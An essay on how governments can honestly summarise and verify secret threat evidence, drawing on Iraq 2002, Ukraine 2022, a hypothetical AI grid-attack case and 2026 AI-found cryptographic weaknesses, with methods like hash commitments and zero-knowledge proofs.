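The intelligence officer in charge of the paper said he had avoided "we" only for style. He did not know whether the paper would name an author, and without one "we" would refer to nobody. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below it was a judgement. This is believable, but a 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt with phrases like "the evidence strongly suggests". Style is an even weaker explanation for leaving out the caveat about chemical stocks, because an editor who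 disliked "we have little specific information" could have written "there is little specific information".

The white paper was also misleading about dissent. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, thought they probably were not. The secret estimate named the department as dissenting, but the white paper said only that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. It attributed the majority view to "most" specialists, although the four agencies that analyse all kinds of intelligence were split two against two. The majority in the secret estimate came from also counting two agencies that mainly collect intelligence.

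Officials told the committee that they leave disagreements between agencies out of public documents because the other country might learn which cover story would be believed. If Iraq knew that an American agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it could claim the same. But the white paper had already published that explanation, so leaving out the department's name kept nothing useful from Iraq. The omission did prevent Americans from learning that the doubters were the experts.

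The declassified summary entirely omitted the Air Force's dissent. The Air Force had the main responsibility for analysing drones, and its intelligence director thought Iraq's new drone was probably for reconnaissance because it was so small.

The public summary added the phrase about the American homeland. The secret estimate said that Iraq would attempt attacks on the United States if its government feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said that the officials responsible for the estimate could not say who had inserted the phrase.

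Senator Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the changes all made the threat look greater. Most did, but the white paper called the tubes a "significant concern", whereas the secret estimate said that the tubes and other purchases were "compelling evidence" of a nuclear programme.

The committee found no evidence that the administration had pressured analysts to change their judgements about the weapons. But officials were already writing the white paper for the White House when they added the estimate's conclusions to it, so it did not begin as a neutral summary. An interagency committee of the National Security Council had asked for the paper in May 2002, four months before anyone requested the estimate. Prados points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft existed by July.

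Even a faithful summary of the secret estimate would have been wrong. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) notes that the committee found that the estimate's main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reports. Analysts had written the estimate in about three weeks instead of the usual months. Some told the committee that the estimate's opening summary was firmer than its body. A CIA biological weapons analyst said, for instance, that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" should have begun with "we assess that". So the summary left out caveats that were in the body, and the white paper left out more.

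The public could not make the comparison until July 2003, four months after the invasion, when the White House released the estimate's main conclusions. A year later the CIA was still withholding most of the rest. *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004) reports that only 14 of the 93 pages the CIA gave the National Security Archive had any text.

### The British dossier of September 2002

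The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes assessments for ministers and had never published anything before, took responsibility for the text. After the war, the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), written by a Committee of Privy Counsellors and usually called the Butler review after its chairman, compared the dossier with the JIC's secret papers.

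It found that the individual statements in the dossier had generally reflected the JIC's judgements fairly, and it saw no evidence that anyone had knowingly embellished them. The fault was in how the dossier described the intelligence behind those statements:

| The JIC's secret assessments | What the public heard |
|---|---|
| "Intelligence remains limited" | Intelligence "provides a fuller picture of Iraqi plans and capabilities" |
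| We "know little" about chemical and biological work "since late 1998" | Intelligence "has provided important insights into Iraqi programmes" |
| Intelligence is "sporadic and patchy" | The picture is "extensive, detailed and authoritative" (Tony Blair, to Parliament) |
| "Although there is very little intelligence", Iraq is probably pursuing nuclear weapons | "Iraq continues to work on developing nuclear weapons" |

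The dossier warned that intelligence "cannot tell us about everything", but it also said that the need to protect sources limited the detail it could give. Readers could easily conclude that the government had firmer evidence it had not published. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that the dossier had already gone to "the outer limits of the intelligence available". An honest statement that officials were withholding detail therefore made the case look stronger than it was.

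Some of the sources were also weak. In mid-September British intelligence circulated a report from "a new source on trial", who described current production of chemical and biological agents. The report reassured the people drafting the dossier, but the agency withdrew it in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the chain of people who had passed it on. Two of the sources that the agency still considered reliable after the war had given a less worrying picture than the others. The public dossier could have said that part of its case rested on a new and untested source without identifying anyone.

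The JIC took on the dossier for a good reason, to stop anyone from exaggerating its judgements. But ministers wanted a document that would win support for a tougher policy. The foreign secretary said it was meant to "make a case", while the JIC's chairman said it was not designed to make a case for anything. The government's communications staff suggested changes to the wording. According to the British Academy, Lord Hutton, the judge who led an earlier inquiry, thought the suggestions might have "subconsciously influenced" the chairman.

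Britain and the United States later changed how they write secret assessments. British assessments now have a front-page box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter from the Iraq Inquiry. In 2004 Congress passed a law that requires reviewers to check whether American assessments express uncertainty properly, which the National Intelligence University traces partly to the Iraq estimate. Both reforms help officials who read the secret assessments, but they help the public only if the published version keeps the caveats.

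### What the United States and Britain said about Ukraine

Starting in November 2021, American and British officials released satellite images of Russian troops near the Ukrainian border and assessments that Russia might invade. In January and February 2022, they accused Russia of planning to install a puppet government in Kyiv and to stage fake attacks as a pretext for war. They also suggested a likely date for the invasion.

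They also warned Russia directly. In early November, President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to say that Washington knew about the plans, and the trip was not secret, as the BBC's *Ukraine* recounts. In 2014, by contrast, senior intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from disclosing what it knew about Russian forces in Ukraine.

Apart from the images, the public got little evidence. In February a State Department spokesman, Ned Price, said Russia was planning to make a fake video to justify an invasion. Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked where the declassified information was. Price answered that he had just delivered it, and Lee replied, "No, you made a series of allegations." Whether or not the plan existed, Lee was right that Price had only made allegations, and readers can't check a summary that contains only a conclusion.

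The French government had more information than Lee, but its intelligence services still did not expect an invasion. According to Dylan and Maguire, they assumed that Russia was bluffing, could not see the American and British sources, and suspected that the two countries were trying to influence French policy. The French services had also been sceptical before the Iraq war, and Russian officials often cited Iraq to discredit the new warnings. The misleading summaries of 2002 thus made accurate ones harder to believe twenty years later. Ukraine's government also misjudged the danger until the last moment.

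Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, which confirmed the main warning, and France's head of military intelligence lost his job. But the invasion did not confirm every plot that officials had described. NDU Press (2023), part of an American military university, suggests the warnings may have stopped Russia from staging the fake attacks because everyone would have expected them, but notes that this assumes Russia needed a pretext. The public would have seen the same thing if Russia had never planned the fake attacks.

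The disclosures did not deter the invasion, but they probably made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine, and they made it easier for Western governments to justify sanctions and military aid. They may also have changed Germany's position. In December its chancellor, Olaf Scholz, was calling a new gas pipeline from Russia a private business matter, but by mid-February he was warning of serious consequences. The Americans and British were also sharing much more with allies in private, so it is hard to know how much the public statements added.

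Some former intelligence officers thought the governments had disclosed too much. Burton Gerber, a former head of the CIA's Soviet division, worried that Putin might learn where his government was leaking and then use the same channels to plant false threats.

### Why the Ukraine warnings did better

The simplest reason the Ukraine statements succeeded is that the assessment of Russia was right. Readers later judge a summary by whether the assessment behind it was correct, regardless of how carefully the summary was written. The statements' success therefore does not show that they were better written than the Iraq dossier. In some ways they were thinner than the dossier, which had chapters of detail.

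Their success was partly due to timing. The Ukraine warning was about the next few weeks, so an official who exaggerated it risked embarrassment almost at once. The Iraq claims were about hidden stocks in a closed country, which made them harder to test, but not impossible. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found little, and the Committee of Privy Counsellors was surprised that nobody in Britain re-evaluated the intelligence as a result. If the dossier had stated what the inspectors should expect to find, the public could have asked about this before the war.

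Outsiders also had their own evidence about Ukraine. Private companies sold satellite pictures of the Russian build-up, and people posted videos of passing convoys. Independent analysts could see field hospitals and bridging equipment, which would be expensive to move for a bluff. In the Iraqi case, nobody outside government could photograph the inside of a laboratory. Even for Ukraine, though, pictures of what the army could do didn't show whether its leader had decided to use it, and French analysts looked at much the same troops and drew the wrong conclusion.

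It is less clear that the difference came from who wrote the statements. Intelligence officials were in charge of both texts in 2002, so politicians could not simply have rewritten the intelligence. In 2021 and 2022 intelligence leaders again took the lead. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged a Russian invasion of Ukraine "highly likely" in late 2021, and officials then built a process for vetting each item before release. Dylan and Maguire think this process reassured intelligence officers who remembered Iraq. It may also have improved the statements, but much of what we know about it comes from people who were involved.

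Officials were not neutral about Ukraine either. They wanted to deter Russia and rally their allies, just as they had wanted support for a tougher policy on Iraq. The Ukraine policy did at least depend on the warning being true, because allies would have been slow to believe the next warning if Russia had not attacked. Officials could then have claimed that they had deterred the attack, though, as Britain could after it sent troops to Kuwait in 1961 to stop an Iraqi invasion that never came.

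Two cases are too few to separate these causes. Still, the most useful questions about a new summary are whether events will soon test its claim and whether outsiders can check part of it, because readers can answer both when the summary is released. The quality of the secret assessment usually becomes clear only years later.

### What a summary of an AI threat should contain

In the grid example, outsiders with access to the model could check whether it can do what the transcript shows, much as they could check for the Russian troops. The intercept is harder to check because it concerns what people intend. The suspension has taken the model away from researchers, so a one-page summary should contain claims they can test without it, such as claims about what rival models can do.

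It should also guard against the specific faults of 2002:

| The summary should give | Because in 2002 |
|---|---|
| The version of the model and the date of the evidence | Readers did not learn how little Britain knew about Iraqi work after 1998 |
| A likelihood for each judgement, and confidence in a separate sentence | The white paper turned judgements into facts |
| The kind and quality of the evidence | The dossier relied partly on an untested source |
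| The names and reasons of agencies that disagree | Readers did not know that the nuclear experts had doubts |
| What would change the authors' minds | Nobody reassessed the intelligence when inspectors found little |
| What officials withheld, why, and whether it is any stronger | The dossier left the impression of firmer secret evidence |
| Who wrote the text and who could edit it | Nobody could explain the phrase about the American homeland |

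Government AI institutes already do some of this when they publish test results. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute also included the kind of caveat that the white paper lost. It warned that the simulation had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-defended network.

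The American institute, CAISI, provides an example of assessment mixed with advocacy. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Test scores can show that one model is easier to misuse than another, but not whether a country should avoid foreign technology. Readers could at least look up the scores and disagree with him. Both institutes were reporting tests, so their work is a better guide to summarising the transcript than to summarising the intercept.

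The Committee of Privy Counsellors preferred that in future the government write its own document, have the JIC check the intelligence in it, and publish it without the JIC's name. This would keep the analysts out of politics. The JIC could instead publish a separate assessment with all its usual caveats and let ministers make their argument elsewhere, but the committee thought this would be less persuasive. For an AI restriction, the second option seems better to me, because the public needs to know what the analysts think more than the government needs help persuading it. The Commerce Department has particular reason to keep the assessment and the argument in separate documents, because it contains both CAISI and the export control bureau.

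Here is an invented summary for the grid example:

> **Public summary, 3 March: use of Model A in attacks on power grids.** A foreign group is likely (55–80%) to try to use Model A against a power company within six months, but such an attempt is unlikely (20–45%) to cause a blackout. We have moderate confidence in the first judgement, which rests on one stream of intelligence that we consider reliable but could not confirm. The group may have been boasting to attract recruits. We have low confidence in the second judgement because we do not know how many power companies have repaired the weakness involved. The energy department thinks an attempt is very unlikely (5–20%) to cause a blackout because it believes most operators have made the repair, but the intelligence agency thinks many smaller ones have not. We tested the version of Model A on sale since 10 February. With its safeguards on,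 it produced a working attack on a simulated grid in 6 of 20 attempts, while two rival models produced none in 20 attempts each. The simulation had no staff looking for intruders, so a real grid would be harder to attack. To protect a source, we left out the group's name and how we learned of its plans. We also left out the prompts and the attack code because others could use them. We have no stronger evidence than we describe here, and no sign that the group has chosen a target. We would reconsider if a rival model produced the same attack, or if operators confirmed the repair. Analysts at the testing institute and the intelligence agency wrote this summary, and the officials who suspended the model did not edit it. We will update it by 1 June.

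Officials might object to parts of this. The group would learn that the government does not know its target. In 2002 American officials left out a section on when Saddam Hussein might use his weapons, partly because publishing it would be "telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". If only a few people knew of the plan, even "one stream of intelligence" might reveal too much, and officials would have to write "limited reporting" instead. They could make that change and leave out the point about the target without altering the likelihoods, the test results or the dissent.

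Citizens can use the numbers to debate whether the restriction is justified. If an attempt is 55–80% likely and has a 20–45% chance of causing a blackout, the overall risk within six months is about 11–36%. On the energy department's figures, it is about 3–16%. Someone could accept the whole summary and still think that a 3% risk does not justify taking the model away from several million people, especially if the remaining operators could make the repair within a few weeks. The power companies could confirm or deny the repair without seeing the intercept, and rival developers could run the tests on their own models if officials gave them the prompts in confidence.

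## How can evidence be checked when publishing it would be dangerous?

Officials can summarise an intercept fairly while leaving out its source. It is harder to do this with the transcript from the grid example, because a sceptic who wants to confirm that the model produces a working attack needs the same prompts as an attacker who wants to carry one out.

### Why declassification does not help

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted such risks by how dangerous information reaches people. A *data hazard* is specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or the prompts in the transcript. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without detail. If officials announced only that some prompt gets the model to attack a grid, skilled people would know that it was worth looking for one. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention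 to something already public. If an old engineering journal described the grid's weakness, the suspension might lead people to look for the article.

Bostrom also lists template hazards (bad examples that people copy), signalling hazards (messages that reveal something about the sender) and evocation hazards (wording that provokes a harmful state of mind). He separately classifies hazards by their effects, and of these officials mainly fear the *enemy hazard*, in which information makes an adversary stronger.

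Declassifying a document changes who may lawfully read it, but not what a reader can do with it. If the evidence includes prompts that an attacker could use, they would work just as well after a President declassified them. Deleting the prompts removes the data hazard, which is the risk from specific details, but the remaining text may still be an idea hazard if the general idea is enough to help an attacker.

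Secrecy can also increase the danger. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The journalist Howard Morland, who wrote the article at issue in the 1979 *Progressive* case, had no security clearance. He worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from published sources, interviews and official tours of weapons plants. When the Department of Energy saw a draft, it said parts were Restricted Data and offered to rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

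Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. The government's experts told him that important parts of the article were not already public. This claim mattered a great deal, because a ban achieves little if the same facts are in a library.

Outsiders could test that claim without seeing the secret statements. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found detailed reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the public library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials said they had declassified the reports by mistake, and withdrew them. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter about the bomb by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the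 article in November.

By suing, the government also created a hazard, because it suggested that an amateur had got the physics in his article largely right. Readers would normally have wondered whether he had. Officials could hardly have avoided this if they wanted a court to stop publication, but they could have searched their own library before suing.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The research might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, but it might also help someone make one.

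The US government had funded the work, so it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the unpublished papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board wanted the government to share those details with scientists and health officials who needed them.

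Officials did not manage to set up a system for sharing the details of two H5N1 bird flu papers with selected people around the world while keeping them from everyone else. Export controls and freedom of information law made this difficult. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again in late March to consider revised versions of both papers and hear a classified briefing. This time it voted to let both scientists publish, unanimously for Kawaoka and 12 to 6 for Fouchier. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. Members said the new versions made the benefits clearer and the danger look smaller. For instance, Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials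 had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

Experts who have read all the evidence can still disagree about how dangerous it is. In December, officials could truthfully have said that every expert on the board considered the details too dangerous to publish. By April that would have been false, although the experiments were the same. The public learned of the disagreement from the 12 to 6 vote, which revealed nothing about the virus.

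### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Much of the internet relies on *public-key cryptography*, which protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that should be extremely hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could break the two most common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so NIST, the American standards agency, has published *post-quantum* standards based on different mathematics. Nobody has such a computer yet, and many organisations had planned to take years to switch.

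In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI companies had learned to break encryption in use. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes much of the early talk to a misreading of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had guessed that the companies were holding back major discoveries. The Cryptography Incident Review Group formed around the same time. Its 21 members planned to advise on how to disclose a break and tell those affected, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*. Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that there was no public evidence of a practical break when the group started.

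On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's view that these discoveries, alongside quantum computing, present "a significant threat". The same day, however, the NSA and two other agencies wrote jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

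Officials did not name an algorithm, so people guessed. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, while stressing that it was not a practical break. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to that research. The guess was reasonable but wrong, and it could have done harm. Anyone who believed it might have delayed switching because they thought the weakness was in the systems the NSA was telling them to adopt.

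Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) corrected the mistake on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, was unrelated to Anthropic's paper, and affected other algorithms in current use. The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

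Two days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies wrote that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies planned to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

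### How people reacted

Late on 2 December, eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's advice in a two-sentence text, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They gave no evidence. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that officials had briefed the company on something important. He couldn't give details, but told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

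Other experts tried to work out the answer. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer quoted by Tsai, thought that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA might still serve as a stopgap. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because officials would otherwise have mentioned progress on quantum ones. If he is right, attackers could already work out which systems to target despite the secrecy, but if not, some organisations may have spent the week replacing the wrong systems first.

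Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. On 5 December it traded at about $43,200, more than 25% below its closing price on the day before the NSA's warning, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Other events may have contributed to the fall, but holders had good reason to be nervous because neither the companies nor the government had told them whether the weaknesses affected Bitcoin.

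Reuters could not immediately reconcile the NSA's warning of a "significant threat" with the agencies' reassurance. The two may be compatible, because the NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A weakness that takes years to exploit could therefore still expose a diplomatic cable sent today. Officials could have explained this in one sentence without revealing anything about the weakness.

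### What could the public check?

| Who spoke | Main claim | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA, 2 December | AI companies had found something that weakens cryptography in use | That the advice matched existing plans to adopt the new standards |
| Three American agencies, 2 December | There was no immediate and widespread threat | Nothing, unless an attack proved them wrong |
| Eight companies, 2 December | They supported the government's advice | Whether they switch their own services |
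| The NCSC, 3 December | The discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's paper | That a second government vouched for it, but not what it had examined |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Each had found weaknesses that spare the post-quantum standards | Whether they switch by mid-2027, and whether cryptographers find flaws in the new standards |

Outsiders are mostly limited to checking what the companies do next. If the companies move their systems early despite the expense, that suggests they believe their warning, but it doesn't show that they are right about the mathematics.

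The best argument for withholding the algorithm's name is that defenders hardly need it. They should replace RSA and elliptic curves anyway, whereas an attacker who knew the name could concentrate on one target and perhaps get another AI model to find the weakness. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, also argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that a mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break a system in use. But an organisation with thousands of devices can't replace everything at once, so if only one type of encryption is weak, its engineers need to know which type to replace first.

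### Managed access

*Managed access* means releasing hazardous data only to vetted people, under stated conditions. The bird flu board wanted something like this in 2011, and biologists have since made it work. DNA manufacturers use software to spot dangerous orders. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, in a project led by Microsoft researchers, showed in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins in ways the software often missed.

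The researchers first worked privately for months with the software's makers, who improved it. The updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that the researchers thought most likely to work. The researchers published their general findings and left the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that checks applicants' identity and purpose before giving them access.

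Vetted scientists can repeat the analysis and publish their disagreements. They can confirm that the software missed certain designs, but not that the proteins would hurt anyone, because the researchers designed them on computers and never made them.

In the grid example, a university engineer could apply for the prompts, rerun the test and report whether the attack worked. The public would gain little if the officials who ordered the suspension also chose who got access, since they could turn away their critics. An independent body should choose instead, and publish how many people it refused and why. The engineer must also be free to publish an unwelcome result. Evaluators who work inside AI companies have a similar arrangement, except that the company decides who gets access.

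Every extra reader could leak the data, so managed access suits a hazard that a few dozen people can assess. Everyone else has to trust those people, though at least the assessors need not work for the government.

### Cryptographic commitments

Officials can also prove later that they had a document today. They do this by publishing a *cryptographic commitment*, a code that lets anyone check, once the document is released, that its content hasn't changed. The commitment normally uses a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into a completely different one beginning 185f8db3. As far as anyone knows, nobody can work backwards from a code to an unknown file, or find a second file with the same code.

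For the grid transcript, the sequence might be:

1. On 3 March, officials add a long random number to the end of the transcript and calculate the hash of the whole file.
2. They publish the hash and promise to release the file by 1 September, when the power companies should have repaired the weakness.
3. On 1 September, they publish the transcript and the random number.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash again. If it matches, officials have not changed a single character since March.

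The random number prevents people from guessing what was hashed. If the December companies had hashed only an algorithm's name, anyone could have hashed every likely name and looked for a match.

When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published hashes of documents about software vulnerabilities that the model had found and the software's makers had not yet repaired. It promised to release the documents later. Anthropic therefore knew the technique, but it and OpenAI included no hash in their December statement. Adding one would have taken almost no effort and revealed nothing about the weaknesses. It would also have let the public check, years later, whether the companies had described their findings accurately.

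A commitment does not show that a document is true, because officials can hash a false document too. They could also commit to five versions of the transcript and reveal the most convenient one, or never reveal anything. They can reduce these problems by publishing a numbered list of the documents in the file, with a hash and a release date for each. They could then release a dissenting memorandum in June and the prompts in September, and the public could tell if document 7 never appeared.

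### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million, so if she is right every time, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, although he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

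In March 2026 Google used a more complicated version of this method to announce a better way for a quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the attack needs fewer than half a million physical *qubits*, the basic units of a quantum computer. That was nearly 20 times fewer than in earlier estimates, though still far more than existing machines have. The researchers wanted people to know that the threat was closer, but thought it irresponsible to publish the *circuits*, the sequences of operations a quantum computer would carry out. Google had also consulted the American government, according to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

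Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, tests it on 9,024 random inputs and counts its operations. Google then produced a proof that the program had accepted its circuit. The program derived the inputs from the circuit itself, which made it hard for Google to pick easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing. Google also published a SHA-256 hash of the circuit, which committed it to that circuit.

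The proof showed only that Google had a circuit of a certain size for the most computationally demanding step of the attack. Babbush and colleagues used ordinary scientific argument to extend this result to the whole attack, and then to estimate that a machine could break a key in about nine minutes. Readers still had to judge their assumptions about the hardware, such as how often a qubit makes an error.

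The proof also depended on the program having no mistakes, but it had some. In April the security firm Trail of Bits found faults that let it forge a proof of a circuit much better than Google's. The forgery passed Google's check, even though the circuit supposedly used none of the operations that make such attacks difficult. Google repaired the program, and the faults did not affect its scientific claims. The firm's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) concludes that such proofs "redistribute trust", because people rely less on scientific experts and more on programmers and cryptographers. Trail of Bits could find the faults only because Google had published the program, so a government that kept its checking program secret would be unlikely to convince anyone with its proof.

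Officials might use this method for the grid transcript if engineers agreed on a public simulator of a power grid. Without revealing the attack, officials could then prove that they have one that shuts down the simulated grid. Proving that the AI model wrote the attack would be much harder. No program can check whether the people in the intercept meant what they said.

For the December weaknesses, a simpler test might work. Outside cryptographers could publish a lock for which nobody knows the key, and the companies could return the key. This would show that they can break the system without revealing their method. But it would reveal which system is weak, and it would fail if the companies had found only a shortcut that cuts the computation for an attack by a factor of thousands but still leaves too much to be practical. A proof like Google's could cover a shortcut, but its final form also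 relies on elliptic curves. If Valsorda's guess is right, people might want a proof based on different mathematics.

### Independent replication

On 2 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that needed slightly more qubits than Google's secret ones but fewer of the resource-intensive operations. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved in Two Months*, counts 63 days between the two announcements. Anyone can examine Schrottenloher's circuits, so his work supports Google's estimate better than the hidden proof did.

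Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, congratulated him and concluded, "We should just publish openly." Gidney thought that the secrecy had drawn attention to the problem (Bostrom's *attention hazard*) and that telling people a solution existed had made it easier to find (Bostrom's *idea hazard*). He also worried that the announcement had shown people whom to threaten for the details, which Bostrom calls a *knowing-too-much hazard*. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, adds the more general objection that other scientists cannot build on a method they cannot see.

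A delay can still be useful. Two months did little to protect elliptic-curve cryptography, which will take years to replace, but might be enough for power companies to repair one weakness. Google's secret was also unusually easy to rediscover, because its researchers had already published the main technique in an earlier paper.

When an outsider replicates a dangerous result without help, people have more reason to believe it. There is also less reason to keep it secret, since an attacker could presumably do the same. Officials should therefore reconsider whether to keep a finding secret whenever someone else discovers it independently.

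In December, the two companies offered only a partial replication. They wrote that they had "separately" found weaknesses, but not that they had found the same ones. Whitehouse called the discovery valid without saying whether the NCSC's mathematicians had worked through the attack themselves or accepted the American analysis. Cryptographers can often check an attack once they have the details, so the companies could show the details to a few members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group and let those members publish a one-line verdict. The companies did not mention the group in their statement.

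In the grid example, a second laboratory would add the most if it started from scratch. Officials could give Britain's AI Security Institute the suspended model and the public simulator, but not the transcript, and ask how often it could produce a working attack. If the institute received only the transcript, it might repeat the original tester's mistake of switching the safeguards off. If it found no attack, it might simply have missed the right prompts, so it could then try the original prompts.

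### From a proven flaw to a justified restriction

These methods work much better for the transcript than for the intercept:

| Method | The transcript | The intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Vetted engineers can rerun the prompts | Cleared linguists can check the translation, but there is nothing to rerun |
| Commitment | Shows later that officials did not rewrite it | Does the same, if officials ever release it |
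| Zero-knowledge proof | Could show that a hidden attack works on a public simulator | Cannot show that the message was sincere |
| Replication | A second laboratory can look for the attack | Only a government with its own sources can confirm the plan |

If every check on the transcript succeeds, the public knows that the model can produce an attack on a grid, but not whether anyone intends to use it. A group that hates the power company may have no computer experts, or may have experts good enough not to need the model. To support a claim about intentions, officials need evidence like the intercept.

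Even if the plan was real, the suspension may have been disproportionate. Officials can usually publish the evidence about proportionality, such as how much users lost, without helping an attacker, and citizens can argue about it without special mathematics.

In the December case too, even a perfect proof that the cryptographic weaknesses exist would not settle how strict AI safeguards should be. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If the weaknesses are real, this may keep criminals from finding more of them, but it may also hinder honest cryptographers, who look for weaknesses so that others can repair them. The companies themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

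## How far should people believe a threat claim they cannot check?

Few citizens will rerun a transcript or check a hash. Usually they hear an official say that a threat is serious and have to decide how much to believe. An official's claim is some evidence even without proof, so they shouldn't ignore it. How strong that evidence is depends on how often officials make such claims when the threat is not serious.

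### What a bare claim is worth

Suppose that before officials say anything, a citizen thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI model poses a severe threat. She thinks officials would announce a real threat 90% of the time. If there were no real threat, she thinks they would still announce one 30% of the time, because they had misread an intercept, wanted to be on the safe side or disliked the company.

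In 1,000 cases like this, the threat would be real in 100, and officials would announce 90 of those. They would also announce 270 of the 900 cases where it is not real. Of the 360 announcements, 90 would be true, so hearing one should raise a citizen's estimate that the threat is real from 10% to 25%.

*Bayes' rule* gives the same answer faster. It multiplies the starting odds, which are 1 to 9 for a 10% chance, by how many times more likely the evidence is if the threat is real than if it isn't. Here that number is 90% divided by 30%, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 9, or again a 25% chance.

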